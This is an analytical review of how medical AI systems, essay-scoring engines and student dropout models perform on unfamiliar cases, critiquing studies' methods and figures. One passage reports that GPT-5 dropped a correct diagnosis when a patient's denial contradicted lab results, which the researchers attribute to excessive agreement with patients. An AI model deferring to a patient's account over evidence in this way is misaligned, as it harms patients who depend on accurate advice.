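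The systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations, or 21%. Copilot and Sarvam 105B passed 8 cases each, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and Perplexity Sonar 2.0 passed 7, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek Vision passed 5. These differences are too small to rank the systems. All seven failed on 11 cases, including that of a 73-year-old woman who fell three years after a knee replacement and had knee pain. Most systems diagnosed a fracture near the implant, but some put it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the joint again, which the graders considered unnecessary. None of the failed answers expressed uncertainty.

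The systems often made the same mistake. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority chose the same wrong option, and on one hip X-ray all seven systems missed the same second fracture. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to similar training data, and conclude that asking another vendor's system does not provide a true second opinion. Their warning is sound for cases like these, but their explanation is doubtful. Several of the wrong options were answers the systems had already given when asked the same question without options, so the test's design accounts for some of the agreement. Physicians might also have made the same mistakes, but none took the test.

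Six of the scenarios appeared both as multiple-choice and as open questions. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed in one format and failed in the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute these differences to the format, but some are probably due to chance. Each system answered each question only once, and they also note that the same system sometimes gave different answers on different dates.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. The surgeon who led the grading also chose the cases and wrote the options, and the researchers may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they keep private. Four of Perplexity's runs failed for technical reasons and seem to count against it. Xia's November study used newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

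The studies differ in their models, scoring and use of images as well as their choice of cases, so the gap between 98% and 21% doesn't measure the effect of an atypical patient. The low pass rate shows that experts could find real cases that these systems got wrong, but Sharma and colleagues stress that it is not an error rate for ordinary patients. The rate reflects how difficult the cases were, and they may or may not also be far from the training data. Poor image reading can't explain every failure. In the one case without an image, a harmless condition that sounded alarming, six of the seven systems recommended tests for serious disease even though the text contained the explanation.

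### Conversations with patients

Xia's models received the whole history at once, whereas a chatbot that talks to patients has to get it by asking questions. Omar and colleagues reported in 2026 that a patient's communication style changed the advice AI agents gave in online consultations. According to Xia, the patient's style affected what the agent asked next, and so which facts it had when it gave its advice. Xia adds that the study compared relatively few styles and did not separate changes in the diagnosis from changes in its wording.

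If a patient with chest pain talks mostly about being afraid, a chatbot might ask about stress and never find out that the pain spreads to the left arm. The case is harder without that important fact, even if both the disease and the patient's wording are familiar.

Work by Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, also suggests that language models struggle when information is incomplete. In 2025, the team gave 21 models 29 standardised cases in stages, and medical students scored the output at each stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Technology Networks reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. But the models consistently did badly at earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses that could explain the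 first symptoms.

To separate the effect of how patients talk from the effect of missing facts, a benchmark needs patients who know the same things but talk differently. Some newer benchmarks use a language model to simulate such patients. In *BayesBench* (2026), the simulated patient gets one new fact to mention at each turn, along with a reminder either to stay neutral or to stay anxious and resist reassurance. Because the facts arrive at a fixed rate, this design is better suited to testing how the tested model weighs facts than how well it asks for them. *TeleMedBench* (2026) varies the patient's emotion, medical understanding and initiative, but its instructions don't allow these traits to change which facts the patient may reveal.

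### Tone, gender and irrelevant detail

The best evidence that wording itself can change a model's advice comes from *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also tested physicians. GPT-4o rewrote descriptions of patients in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more colourful, or making the tone more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

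On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting them in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. A rewrite might have changed something medically important, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the four kinds of rewriting.

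| | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' figure means little, because selecting cases on which physicians didn't change their minds almost guarantees a figure close to zero. The models' figures are more informative, because cases that left the physicians' recommendation unchanged had probably not become much harder. The new style may have been unfamiliar to the models, or they may have treated dramatic language as a sign of urgency. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did even before the rewriting, and this tendency generally grew afterwards.

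This result is compatible with Xia's. The five models in this study are all older than the five strongest that Xia tested, and newer models may be steadier. The tasks also differ, since how bad the symptoms sound matters more when judging whether someone needs to see a doctor than when making a textbook diagnosis. Neither study can show which difference has the larger effect.

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sentence giving a patient's age, sex and race to 150 exam questions. Across six models, 20% of the answers changed. That figure probably overstates the effect of demographic information. When a question gave no age in its opening, the added sentence gave it as 45, even if the case was about a newborn, so some questions became contradictory. Models also change their answers when the text stays the same. In Xia's study, Gemma 3 4B was run three times on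 each case and gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in only 27% of cases.

Irrelevant detail can make the important facts in a medical case harder to find. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) added 30% to 50% irrelevant detail to 40 case descriptions. They scored each model's answers on how many of the relevant facts they included, how many of the facts they included were relevant, and how short they were. GPT-5's score fell by 2%, Gemini 3 Pro's by 9%, DeepSeek's by 10% and Qwen3-Max's by 14%.

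Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score by 39% but raised DeepSeek's by 25% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. The score penalises long answers, so part of these changes could reflect length rather than lost or gained information. Lay wording such as "throwing up blood" made almost no difference to the four large models, each of which reversed only about 5% of its correct judgments about urgency. This agrees with Xia's findings.

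Xia's study also shows that keyword counts can exaggerate how much information is lost. When Xia counted the key medical terms in the answers, the poorly educated patient's version seemed to lose 6.9 percentage points of information. Most of this apparent loss came from the models repeating the patient's own words for the main symptom instead of using the medical term. Shen's team instead used a language model as the judge, and clinicians agreed well with it on a sample.

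### Misleading context

In another test, Shen and colleagues made the patient's account conflict with objective findings. In one case, the patient denied drinking alcohol but had blood results typical of liver damage from alcohol, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis after the denial. Overall, GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgments it had got right without the contradiction, compared with 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek.

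Shen and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings made GPT-5 too ready to agree with patients. This is plausible, but they had no version of GPT-5 without that training to compare it with. The numbers are also small, with nine reversals for GPT-5, and the clinicians who wrote the cases all came from one hospital.

A contradiction mainly makes a case harder, because physicians also have to decide whom or what to believe. Such contradictions are familiar, since patients who understate their drinking are common in medical practice and presumably in medical writing.

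A misleading history can also affect how a model reads an image, even when its final answer is right. Sharma and colleagues paired one X-ray with a history that pointed to something else. All seven systems chose the correct option and would have passed a test that checked only that choice, but the graders failed three for misreading the image.

### Medical fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a general model on medical text or images. This could make medical cases more familiar to the model, but it could also weaken abilities it gained in its original training. The clearest test is to compare the fine-tuned model with the general model it was built from.

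Shen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after medical fine-tuning. The two versions seemed about equally good on ordinary cases, but contradictions reversed 50% of the fine-tuned model's correct judgments, up from 27% before fine-tuning. Lay wording reversed 29%, up from 21%. When the researchers changed only a patient's gender, age or place of residence, the model's judgment changed in 13 of 40 pairs, up from 6.

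All three results are in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's description of "systematic" degradation suggests. The paper's significance tests compare the fine-tuned model with itself under stress or with much larger models, but not with the original Qwen3-8B. The largest difference is 14 reversals out of 28 against 9 out of 33, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. The study also covers only one fine-tuned model, so a flaw in that model's training could be the cause.

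For models that read images, the effect varies with the model and even with the phrasing of the question. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, compared two general models, Gemma and LLaVA, with their medical versions, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med. They asked the models about brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer, using 100 images per disease and 12 phrasings of the question.

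On brain tumours, MedGemma's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for Gemma, but LLaVA-Med's was 0.25, compared with 0.66 for LLaVA. Half the images showed disease, so a model that answered "yes" every time would score 0.67. Only MedGemma did clearly better than that. On pneumonia, LLaVA-Med's accuracy was exactly 50% for all six phrasings in the one-word format, apparently because it gave every film the same diagnosis within each phrasing. That diagnosis was "no pneumonia" for two phrasings and "pneumonia" for the other four.

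MedGemma's answers also depended on the format of the question. When the options were "pneumonia" and then "no pneumonia", it classified 56% of the films correctly. Reversing the order raised this to 75% for the same patients.

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning has no consistent benefit. Their figures for the two Gemma models show how much the answer can depend on a single instruction:

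| Instruction | Gemma: correct | Gemma: no clear answer | MedGemma: correct | MedGemma: no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one word | 45% | 22% | 68% | 1% |
| No limit on length | 45% | 20% | 36% | 38% |

When the models could answer with only one word, fine-tuning seems to have helped a great deal. Without that limit, MedGemma often failed to commit to an answer and was right less often than Gemma, though the two were about equally accurate on the questions each answered.

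Fine-tuning can improve answers without making them more robust. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which presents MedGemma, physicians rated 15.4% of the 4B (4-billion-parameter) version's answers to open medical questions as inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Xia found the opposite ranking on the Shanghai cases. MedGemma 1.5 4B was right 54% to 58% of the time in its Chinese and English tests, while Gemma 3 4B was right 63% to 66% of the time. But MedGemma gave the same leading diagnosis in all three runs for only 18% of cases, so Xia draws no conclusion about how fine-tuning affects robustness.

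The larger MedGemma 27B has a better record. It was the steadiest of the five models in Gourabathina and colleagues' triage test, although it was the least accurate on the original descriptions. In Purkayastha and colleagues' study, it was the most accurate, at 87%, and changed the fewest answers, 16%, when the researchers added demographic details. That study also asked models for a small, realistic change to a case that would make another answer correct, such as doubling the patient's weight in a question about a drug dose. MedGemma 27B succeeded in 63% of its attempts, compared with 25% for all six models together, though another language model judged the realism of most of the changes.

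Other medical models did less well. OpenBioLLM, with 8 billion parameters, changed its answers more often than any other model in the demographic test. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that MedGemma 27B was one of only three models whose reasoning stayed strong as the questions became more complex. Meditron 3-70B, a larger medical model, named the wrong organism when answering one of the hardest questions.

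The low refusal rates that Ghosh and colleagues found for medical models may also be due more to size than to specialisation, since LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small general model, had a similarly low rate of 36%. MedGemma 27B's steadiness may likewise come from the underlying Gemma model rather than the medical training, since neither the triage study nor the demographic one included a general Gemma model of the same size.

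## Automated scoring of student writing

A testing company that trains its own essay scorer knows what is in the training data, which a hospital using a large language model usually doesn't. The company can therefore test directly how the scorer performs on questions, rubrics or groups of students that were not in those data.

A scoring engine learns from answers that people have scored. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure for STAAR, the state's standardised tests. Students first answer new questions in a field test that doesn't affect their results. Teachers agree on scores for a selection of these answers, and human scorers study the examples and must pass a qualifying test. Developers then train the engine on field-test answers and their human scores, and check it on answers they kept out of training. Because the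 engine is trained to predict the score a person would give, it also learns any habits that the scorers share.

### Measuring agreement with people

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the squared differences between the engine's scores and the human scores with the differences that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference on the same essay) / (average squared difference over all pairings of a human score with an engine score)

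A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose people score ten essays and give four 1s, two 2s and four 3s. Three engines score the same essays:

| Engine | Exact agreement | Difference, same essay | Difference, all pairings | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one 1 and one 3 as 2 | 80% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.86 |
| Scores one 1 as 3 and one 3 as 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
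| Scores every essay as 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The top two engines make the same number of mistakes, but squaring makes a two-point mistake count four times as much as a one-point mistake. The bottom engine always gives the same score, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest a network might on very unfamiliar inputs. Its average score is exactly right, but its QWK is zero.

### New questions, rubrics and writers

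Changing the rubric causes a concept shift, while scoring a new group of writers causes a covariate shift. A new question also causes a covariate shift if the scoring engine receives the question along with the essay.

Cross-prompt scoring means scoring essays on a question for which the model had no training essays. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 27B, an open language model. The model was fine-tuned on 480 essays answering two questions from TOEFL, a test of English for speakers of other languages. It was then tested on 12,100 essays answering eight other questions. Human raters had sorted these essays into low, medium and high bands.

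The model chose the same band as the raters for 78% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.702, and was two bands off for only two essays. QWK ranged from 0.677 to 0.730 across the eight questions. The model did about equally well whether or not a question was close in topic to the training questions.

This is good evidence that a fine-tuned language model can score essays on new questions of the same type, but it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost because the questions were new. In earlier work on the two training questions, the same type of model had a QWK of 0.828, but on a finer scale, so the figures aren't comparable. Liu, Lu and Qi (2025) provide a closer comparison. They fine-tuned models on 3,192 essays answering the same eight questions and reached 0.81 on the three-band scale. They had almost seven times as many training essays, so the new questions may account for only part of the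 0.11 gap.

Gayed's model gave the middle band to 42% of the low essays and 27% of the high ones. Kang's result predicts a shift toward the middle, but the model was far from giving every essay the same score. It might also shift scores toward the middle on familiar questions.

In cross-rubric scoring, a model applies a rubric for which its training data included no scored essays. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) used 500 argumentative essays by American students, each scored from 0 to 4 on six rubrics, such as use of counterarguments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on four rubrics and tested it on the other two, including the text of the new rubric in the input. They repeated this until they had tested every rubric as a new one. Their main measure, macro F1, averages the F1 scores for the five possible marks, so rare marks count as much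 as common ones.

| Model | Exact agreement | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 37% | 0.222 |
| Llama, fine-tuned; new rubrics and new essays | 40% | 0.353 |
| The same, also trained to rate general traits of the essay | 44% | 0.403 |
| Llama, fine-tuned; new rubrics, but essays seen under old ones | 47% | 0.431 |
| GPT-5, no fine-tuning | 53% | 0.450 |

All these scores are low, but it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the change of rubric, because there is no result for the same model on familiar rubrics. The traits, such as how clearly an essay states its main claim, are meant to carry over from one rubric to another. Their benefit is uncertain, since two of the four ways Kumar and colleagues used them lowered macro F1. GPT-5 did best, despite having no training on any of the rubrics, so a strong general model may be a better choice than a small specialised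 one when a school has just changed its criteria.

Gayed's essays came from speakers of 11 languages, so they can also be used to test whether the model scores different groups of writers fairly. Among essays that human raters had put in the same band, the model gave higher marks on average to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones. The average gap on a five-point scale was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. The model put 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

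The model scored essays by Korean speakers below the average for their band and essays by Spanish speakers above it. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this gap, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them (56 and 52).

Gayed leaves open whether the gap reflects bias or real differences in quality within each band. The figures fit the second explanation well. Across the 11 languages, the share of a group's essays in the high band correlates at about 0.94 with the model's tendency to mark that group up. Even a fair scorer would produce this pattern, because a stronger group's medium essays will tend to lie near the top of that band. But a model that inferred the writer's first language and used it to guess the mark, as X-ray networks can use age or sex, could produce the same pattern. The raters' original half-point scores could help settle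 the question, but the public data contain only the bands.

Comparing groups by QWK can be misleading. QWK was 0.53 for German speakers and 0.68 for Italian speakers, although exact agreement was about 76% for both. Almost all the German speakers' essays were in the medium or high band. When scores vary less, the disagreement expected by chance is smaller, so the same number of mistakes gives a lower QWK.

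### General language models as markers

A university can also give a general language model an essay and a rubric, without training it on any scored essays. With older models, this worked much worse than fine-tuning. According to Gayed, GPT-3 had a QWK of only 0.388 on the TOEFL essays, and on a related set, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 outperformed a GPT-4 that had not been fine-tuned.

In a 2026 test described in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, three leading models marked 761 undergraduate essays. They chose the same degree class as the human markers about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst essays. Agreement ranged from 35% to 63% depending on the university, according to ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*. An agreement rate of one half can be matched without reading the essays. If half of a department's essays deserve an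 upper second, a marker who gives every essay an upper second will be right half the time.

AI tools typically give higher marks than people, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). In the study it covers, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays against seven criteria. The overall marks were fairly close to the human marks on average, but there were large gaps on individual criteria.

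The Cambridge result suggests that this generosity may depend on the students. Suppose a model gives every essay a mark halfway between the correct one and 65. An essay worth 55 then gets 60, and one worth 75 gets 70. The model will look generous in a class whose correct average is below 65 and harsh in a class whose correct average is above it. If a model added three marks to every essay, a university could subtract them, but subtracting a fixed number won't correct marks drawn towards the middle. And if the model's marks don't distinguish good essays from mediocre ones, rescaling the marks can't separate them.

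In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human markers on structured physics questions, essays and scientific plots. They measured the accuracy of the marks separately from the ranking of the students. As the title indicates, a model that marks one kind of work well may not mark another kind validly.

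A model accessed over the internet can also change even if the essays and rubric stay the same. Gayed cites a 2024 study by Pack and colleagues in which models' marks correlated less closely with human marks on the later of two dates, possibly because the providers had updated the models. A university would have to repeat its checks after each update.

### Nonsense essays and how engines screen for them

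Automated essay scorers have a long history of giving high marks to nonsense. In 2001, researchers at the testing organisation ETS reported on a contest that invited experts to fool its scoring engine, e-rater. One expert wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and got the top score. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. A commercial engine gave one BABEL essay 5.4 out of 6.

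These scoring engines relied on features such as length and rare words, which correlate with good marks when students are trying to write well. These shortcut features stop predicting quality once someone writes to exploit them.

Developers now add separate checks for odd answers. The Texas Education Agency's report on the state's reading and writing tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, lists nine condition codes, which are labels its scoring engine can attach to an answer.

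| Condition code | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No Response | The answer is blank | Score of 0 |
| Common Refusal | Only words such as "I don't know", or only symbols | Score of 0 |
| Non-Scorable Language | Mostly Spanish | Score of 0 |
| Not Enough Data | Too few words (eight or fewer for an essay) | Score of 0 |
| Duplicate Text | Mostly the same text copied repeatedly | Score of 0 |
| Prompt Copy Match | 80% of an essay matches the passage, question or directions | Score of 0 |
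| Out of Vocabulary | Too many words that are missing from the training answers | Expert scores it |
| Unusual Scores | The engine's two models differ by more than a point, or a very short essay scores above the minimum | Expert scores it |
| Nonspecific | A statistical model predicts that a person would call the answer unscorable | Expert scores it |

Out of Vocabulary detects unfamiliar inputs by dividing the number of letters in familiar words by the total number of letters. In "I think qwrtz asdfgh", 6 of the 17 letters (35%) are in familiar words. In spring 2024, the engine attached the Out of Vocabulary code to about 65,000 answers, and experts gave 97% to 100% of them a zero, depending on the question. The agency is considering scoring such answers without a human check.

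Unusual Scores uses disagreement between models, as an ensemble does. Many of the roughly 30,000 essays with this code were ordinary work. Experts gave between 8% and 48% of them a zero for ideas, depending on the question.

The Duplicate Text code would flag the essay with 37 repetitions, and the Out of Vocabulary code might flag some of BABEL's rare words. An essay that arranged common words from the topic into meaningless sentences could pass both. The Nonspecific code is best suited to catching such an essay, but the developers couldn't train its model for most questions because human scorers had labelled too few answers as unscorable. None of the codes is designed to detect text written by AI, which requires a different kind of detector.

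Automatic zeros affect far more students than nonsense essays do. In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays and about 16% of third-grade essays got one, mostly because they were too short or largely copied. The Texas Education Agency told school districts in a letter, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), that trained people had scored the answers with condition codes in the previous round. By spring, people scored only those with the last three codes in the table.

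### Sending doubtful answers to people

Texas avoids cross-prompt scoring by training separate models for each question. In spring 2024, students gave 9,690,388 answers to 24 questions (16 short-answer and 8 essay). For each essay, two models predict the scores of two human readers, separately for ideas and for language conventions. The engine then combines the two predictions in each category into one score.

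Another model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score. If this confidence is below the 10th percentile, a person scores the answer, and that score is final. This is a form of selective prediction meant to find errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. According to the agency's 2023 description, many low-confidence answers lie on the border between two scores.

People also score a random tenth of the answers, regardless of the engine's confidence. The developers use some of these scores to retrain the engine on the current year's answers. The original essay models came from a 2022 field test. Shortly after the April 2024 test ended, the developers retrained all the models on about 232,000 new answers and rescored every response. Retraining can correct for changes in how students write and how people score. But two readers had agreed on the scores for most of the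 new training answers, so clear cases were overrepresented. The published agreement figures describe the retrained models and don't show how much retraining helped.

Either the original or the retrained model could send an answer to a person when its confidence was low, and together they sent about 16% of answers. For one seventh-grade essay question, they sent 24%. If each model had flagged only a tenth of the answers to that question, the total could not have exceeded 20%. At least one model was therefore less confident about the live answers than about the ones its developers had used to set the threshold, which is a useful sign of distribution shift.

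The table compares agreement in the random and low-confidence samples. The last two rows show average QWKs for single readers' scores, which use a coarser scale than the final essay scores.

| QWK | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: engine and final human score | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Short answers: two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Essays: engine and final human score, range | 0.81–0.92 | 0.38–0.76 |
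| Essays: two people | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Essays: each of the two models and a person | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.45 and 0.49 |

On ordinary short answers, the engine agreed with the final human score slightly better than two human scorers agreed with each other. About a quarter of the short answers in the random sample had been used to train the engine, but agreement on held-out answers was also 0.86.

The agency concludes from the low-confidence sample that the engine scores these answers badly and that people should score them. This is convincing for short answers, because the engine's agreement fell much more than people's did. On essays, people did almost as badly as the engine, so a human score is not much more dependable, and a third reader might well disagree with the first two. Some of the fall in agreement may also come from a narrower range of scores, which lowers QWK.

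The engine also did about equally well across groups of students. For students still learning English, who made up 23% of the random sample, its QWK was 0.82 for essay conventions and 0.87 for ideas, the same as for white students. English learners weren't a new group for the engine, since the training answers came from the same sample.

These comparisons leave out every answer with a condition code. The random check also skipped the automatic zeros, so it can't show how many of those scores a person would have changed.

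### The 2026 rescoring

Texas school districts can pay to have a person rescore an answer, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, Menchaca (2026) reports that requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, of which computers had originally scored 58% and people 42%.

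The engine's 58% share of the raised scores is smaller than its share of all scoring in 2024, when it scored about 72% of answers alone. If it scored a similar share in 2026 and districts had chosen answers at random, an answer first scored by a person would have been almost twice as likely to have its score raised as one first scored by the engine.

That doesn't show that people are worse scorers either, because they get the low-confidence answers, on which any two scorers are more likely to disagree. Districts also choose which answers to send for rescoring, and are most likely to choose those whose scores look too low. Menchaca reports that corrections doubled in 2026 while requests tripled, so the share of requests that led to a correction fell from roughly 30% to 21%. One explanation is that districts had first sent the cases most likely to be corrected.

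Rescoring would raise many of these scores even if people had scored everything the first time. In the 2024 random sample, two human scorers disagreed on 15% of short answers and on about a third of essays when scoring ideas or conventions. If a district sends only answers that seem to deserve higher scores, most changes will be upward. David DeMatthews, an education researcher at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results concerned him but weren't decisive evidence that automated scoring was lowering scores.

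The random sample from 2024 is better evidence because nobody chose its answers for their scores. It shows no sign that the engine was harsher than people overall, and on short answers the engine's average score was very slightly higher. The state could check whether this still held in 2026 by publishing the same comparison for that year and having people score a random sample of the answers automatically scored zero.

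Small scoring errors can have serious consequences for a school. The Austin Chronicle reports that after rescoring in December 2025, 38 campuses in the Arlington district received higher ratings, and some moved from an F to a D. The state can take over districts whose ratings stay too low. Hand scoring would not remove such errors. An agency spokesperson told Menchaca that hand scoring would require four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

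## Student-risk models, tutors and AI-text detectors

A person can rescore a doubtful essay the same day, but a college must wait until the next autumn to see whether a first-year student who was predicted to drop out has returned. A college that starts using a dropout model therefore relies for at least a year on evidence from other students, often at other colleges.

### Dropout models at other universities

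Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, tested dropout models from four American public universities on one another's students. The models used grades, courses, admission test scores and demographic details to predict whether a first-year student would enrol again the following autumn. For each university, the researchers tried a model from one other university and, separately, the average of the probabilities predicted by models from all three others. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with a model trained on the university's own past students.

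| University | Students who returned | One outside model | Average of three outside models | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.057 to −0.015 | −0.022 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| B | 57% | −0.041 to +0.004 | +0.025 | −0.10 to +0.15 |
| C | 94% | −0.094 to −0.043 | −0.050 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| D | 98% | −0.039 to +0.019 | +0.003 | −0.13 to +0.13 |

These results are for logistic regression, which did best. Decision trees and neural networks gave similar results.

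Three of the 12 transfers of a single model caused a statistically significant loss, of between 0.057 and 0.094. The averaged models never caused a significant loss, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that they perform as well as local ones. The evidence for this is good only at University A. University B had few students and D had few dropouts, so the test could easily have missed a loss of 0.10 at either. At C, the best estimate is a loss of 0.05.

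The team spent a year converting the four universities' records to a common format, which probably contributed to the success. A college that connects a vendor's model directly to its own records may not do as well.

A transferred model can also have a good AUROC but give inaccurate probabilities. At the three universities whose models made predictions for B, an average of 9% of students left, compared with 43% at B. Unless B's students had much worse records, the averaged model would have greatly underestimated their risk of leaving. B could still use the ranking to decide which students to contact first.

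The models ranked students more accurately in some groups than in others, but transferring the models didn't cause these gaps. Across four groups defined by sex and minority status, the best and worst AUROCs differed by 0.12 to 0.32 even for local models, and transfer did not significantly change any group's result relative to the others. Chance explains part of these gaps, because the highest and lowest of four noisy estimates would differ even if the models ranked every group equally well.

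Gardner and colleagues also describe an earlier, partly successful transfer. In 2014, Jayaprakash and colleagues took a model from one college to four partner institutions. The model had identified 85% of at-risk students at the original college, and it identified between 61% and 84% at the others.

### When the same behaviour means something else

Many newer student-risk models use records of what students click on and submit during a course. Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, tested such models on three computer science courses at two German universities, here called X and Y. In the two courses at X, 62% and 56% of students failed the exam or barely passed, compared with 14% in the course at Y. Models trained at X classified students at Y little better than chance.

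Prevalence shift explains part of the failure. When the researchers moved the threshold to match Y's share of at-risk students, the classifications improved. But a university would have to know that share before the exam to do the same.

The two universities also gave students different reasons to hand in exercises. At X, exercises earned bonus points for the exam. At Y, students needed a minimum number of points to take the exam, and the instructor reported that they tended to stop once they had enough. A student who stops handing in exercises near the end of the semester may therefore be giving up at X but may have met the requirement at Y. This is a concept shift, because the same submission record points to different outcomes at the two universities. Y's rule may also have kept some weak students out of the exam, which would help explain the 14%.

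Some of the apparent loss almost certainly reflects overfitting rather than the change of university. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on the X course used for training, which is very high for a model trained on only 104 students. A simpler regression scored 0.73 to 0.81 on the same course and transferred more reliably.

Training a model on many courses can help it work on new ones. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that an early predictor of success trained on one course did not work well on any other, but a model trained on many courses was the best practical choice for four of six new courses.

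Moreno-Marcos, Muñoz-Merino and Delgado Kloos (2026), in *Improving generalizability of predictive models through course-related variables*, trained models on 15 online courses at a Spanish university and tested them on a sixteenth, repeating this for every course. When the models predicted which students would complete less than 75% of the activities, AUROC fell by more than 0.1 in only 2 of the 11 courses where the researchers could calculate it. When the models predicted which students would be inactive for two weeks, AUROC fell by more than 0.1 in 7 of 15 courses (the paper counts 6), and in one course it was 0.40, worse than chance. Some of these courses may have been optional support for classroom teaching, where two weeks of inactivity means little.

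The models' AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for completion on the pooled training courses overstates how well they compare students. In five of the 16 courses, nobody completed 75% of the activities, so a model could gain accuracy just by telling courses apart, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did with hospitals. Still, the AUROC for completion within a single course was at least 0.86 in 9 of 11 courses.

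The pandemic changed how students studied, so data from that period can help test whether models stay accurate over time. *Lessons learned from the student dropout patterns on COVID-19 pandemic* reports little change in who dropped out. Young students in their first semesters, with low incomes, poor grades and little online activity, remained most at risk. *Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift* (2025) examined a dataset in which study behaviour changed, and found that a linear regression with two features predicted performance more accurately than complex models with many. A simple model may stay more accurate when behaviour changes because it has fewer features whose meaning can shift.

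There is much less evidence on transfer in education than in medicine. Patel and colleagues' review of Epic's clinical models covers 34 sites, while Gardner and colleagues described their four-university comparison as the first large-scale study of its kind in higher education. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (2026) notes that most retention studies still cover a single institution. Schwerter and colleagues note that few studies of student-risk models check calibration. Yet about a third of American colleges and universities already use early-warning or predictive software, according to 2019 figures that Schwerter and colleagues cite.

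### Detectors of boredom and confusion

Some teaching software uses pupils' clicks to estimate whether they are bored, confused or frustrated. To build such a detector, developers have classroom observers record how pupils seem to feel, then train a model to predict these records from what each pupil did in the software just beforehand.

Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) found in *Population validity for educational data mining models* that detectors trained on urban, suburban or rural pupils did not transfer well to the other groups. Training on all three groups helped, but the detectors still generalised least well to rural pupils.

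Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) had better results with 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. They grouped the students by demographics and by how they used the platform, and detectors trained on one group worked about as well on the others. These groups may have differed less than urban and rural schools do.

A detector can also lose accuracy at a new school because the task is harder there. In *Generalizing Automated Detection of the Robustness of Student Learning*, Baker, Corbett and Gowda (2013) tested two detectors from a genetics tutor on a new population of high-school students. The detector of whether students could apply their knowledge to new problems lost little accuracy. The detector of whether they were prepared to learn new material lost more, partly because such preparation was generally harder to infer in the new population.

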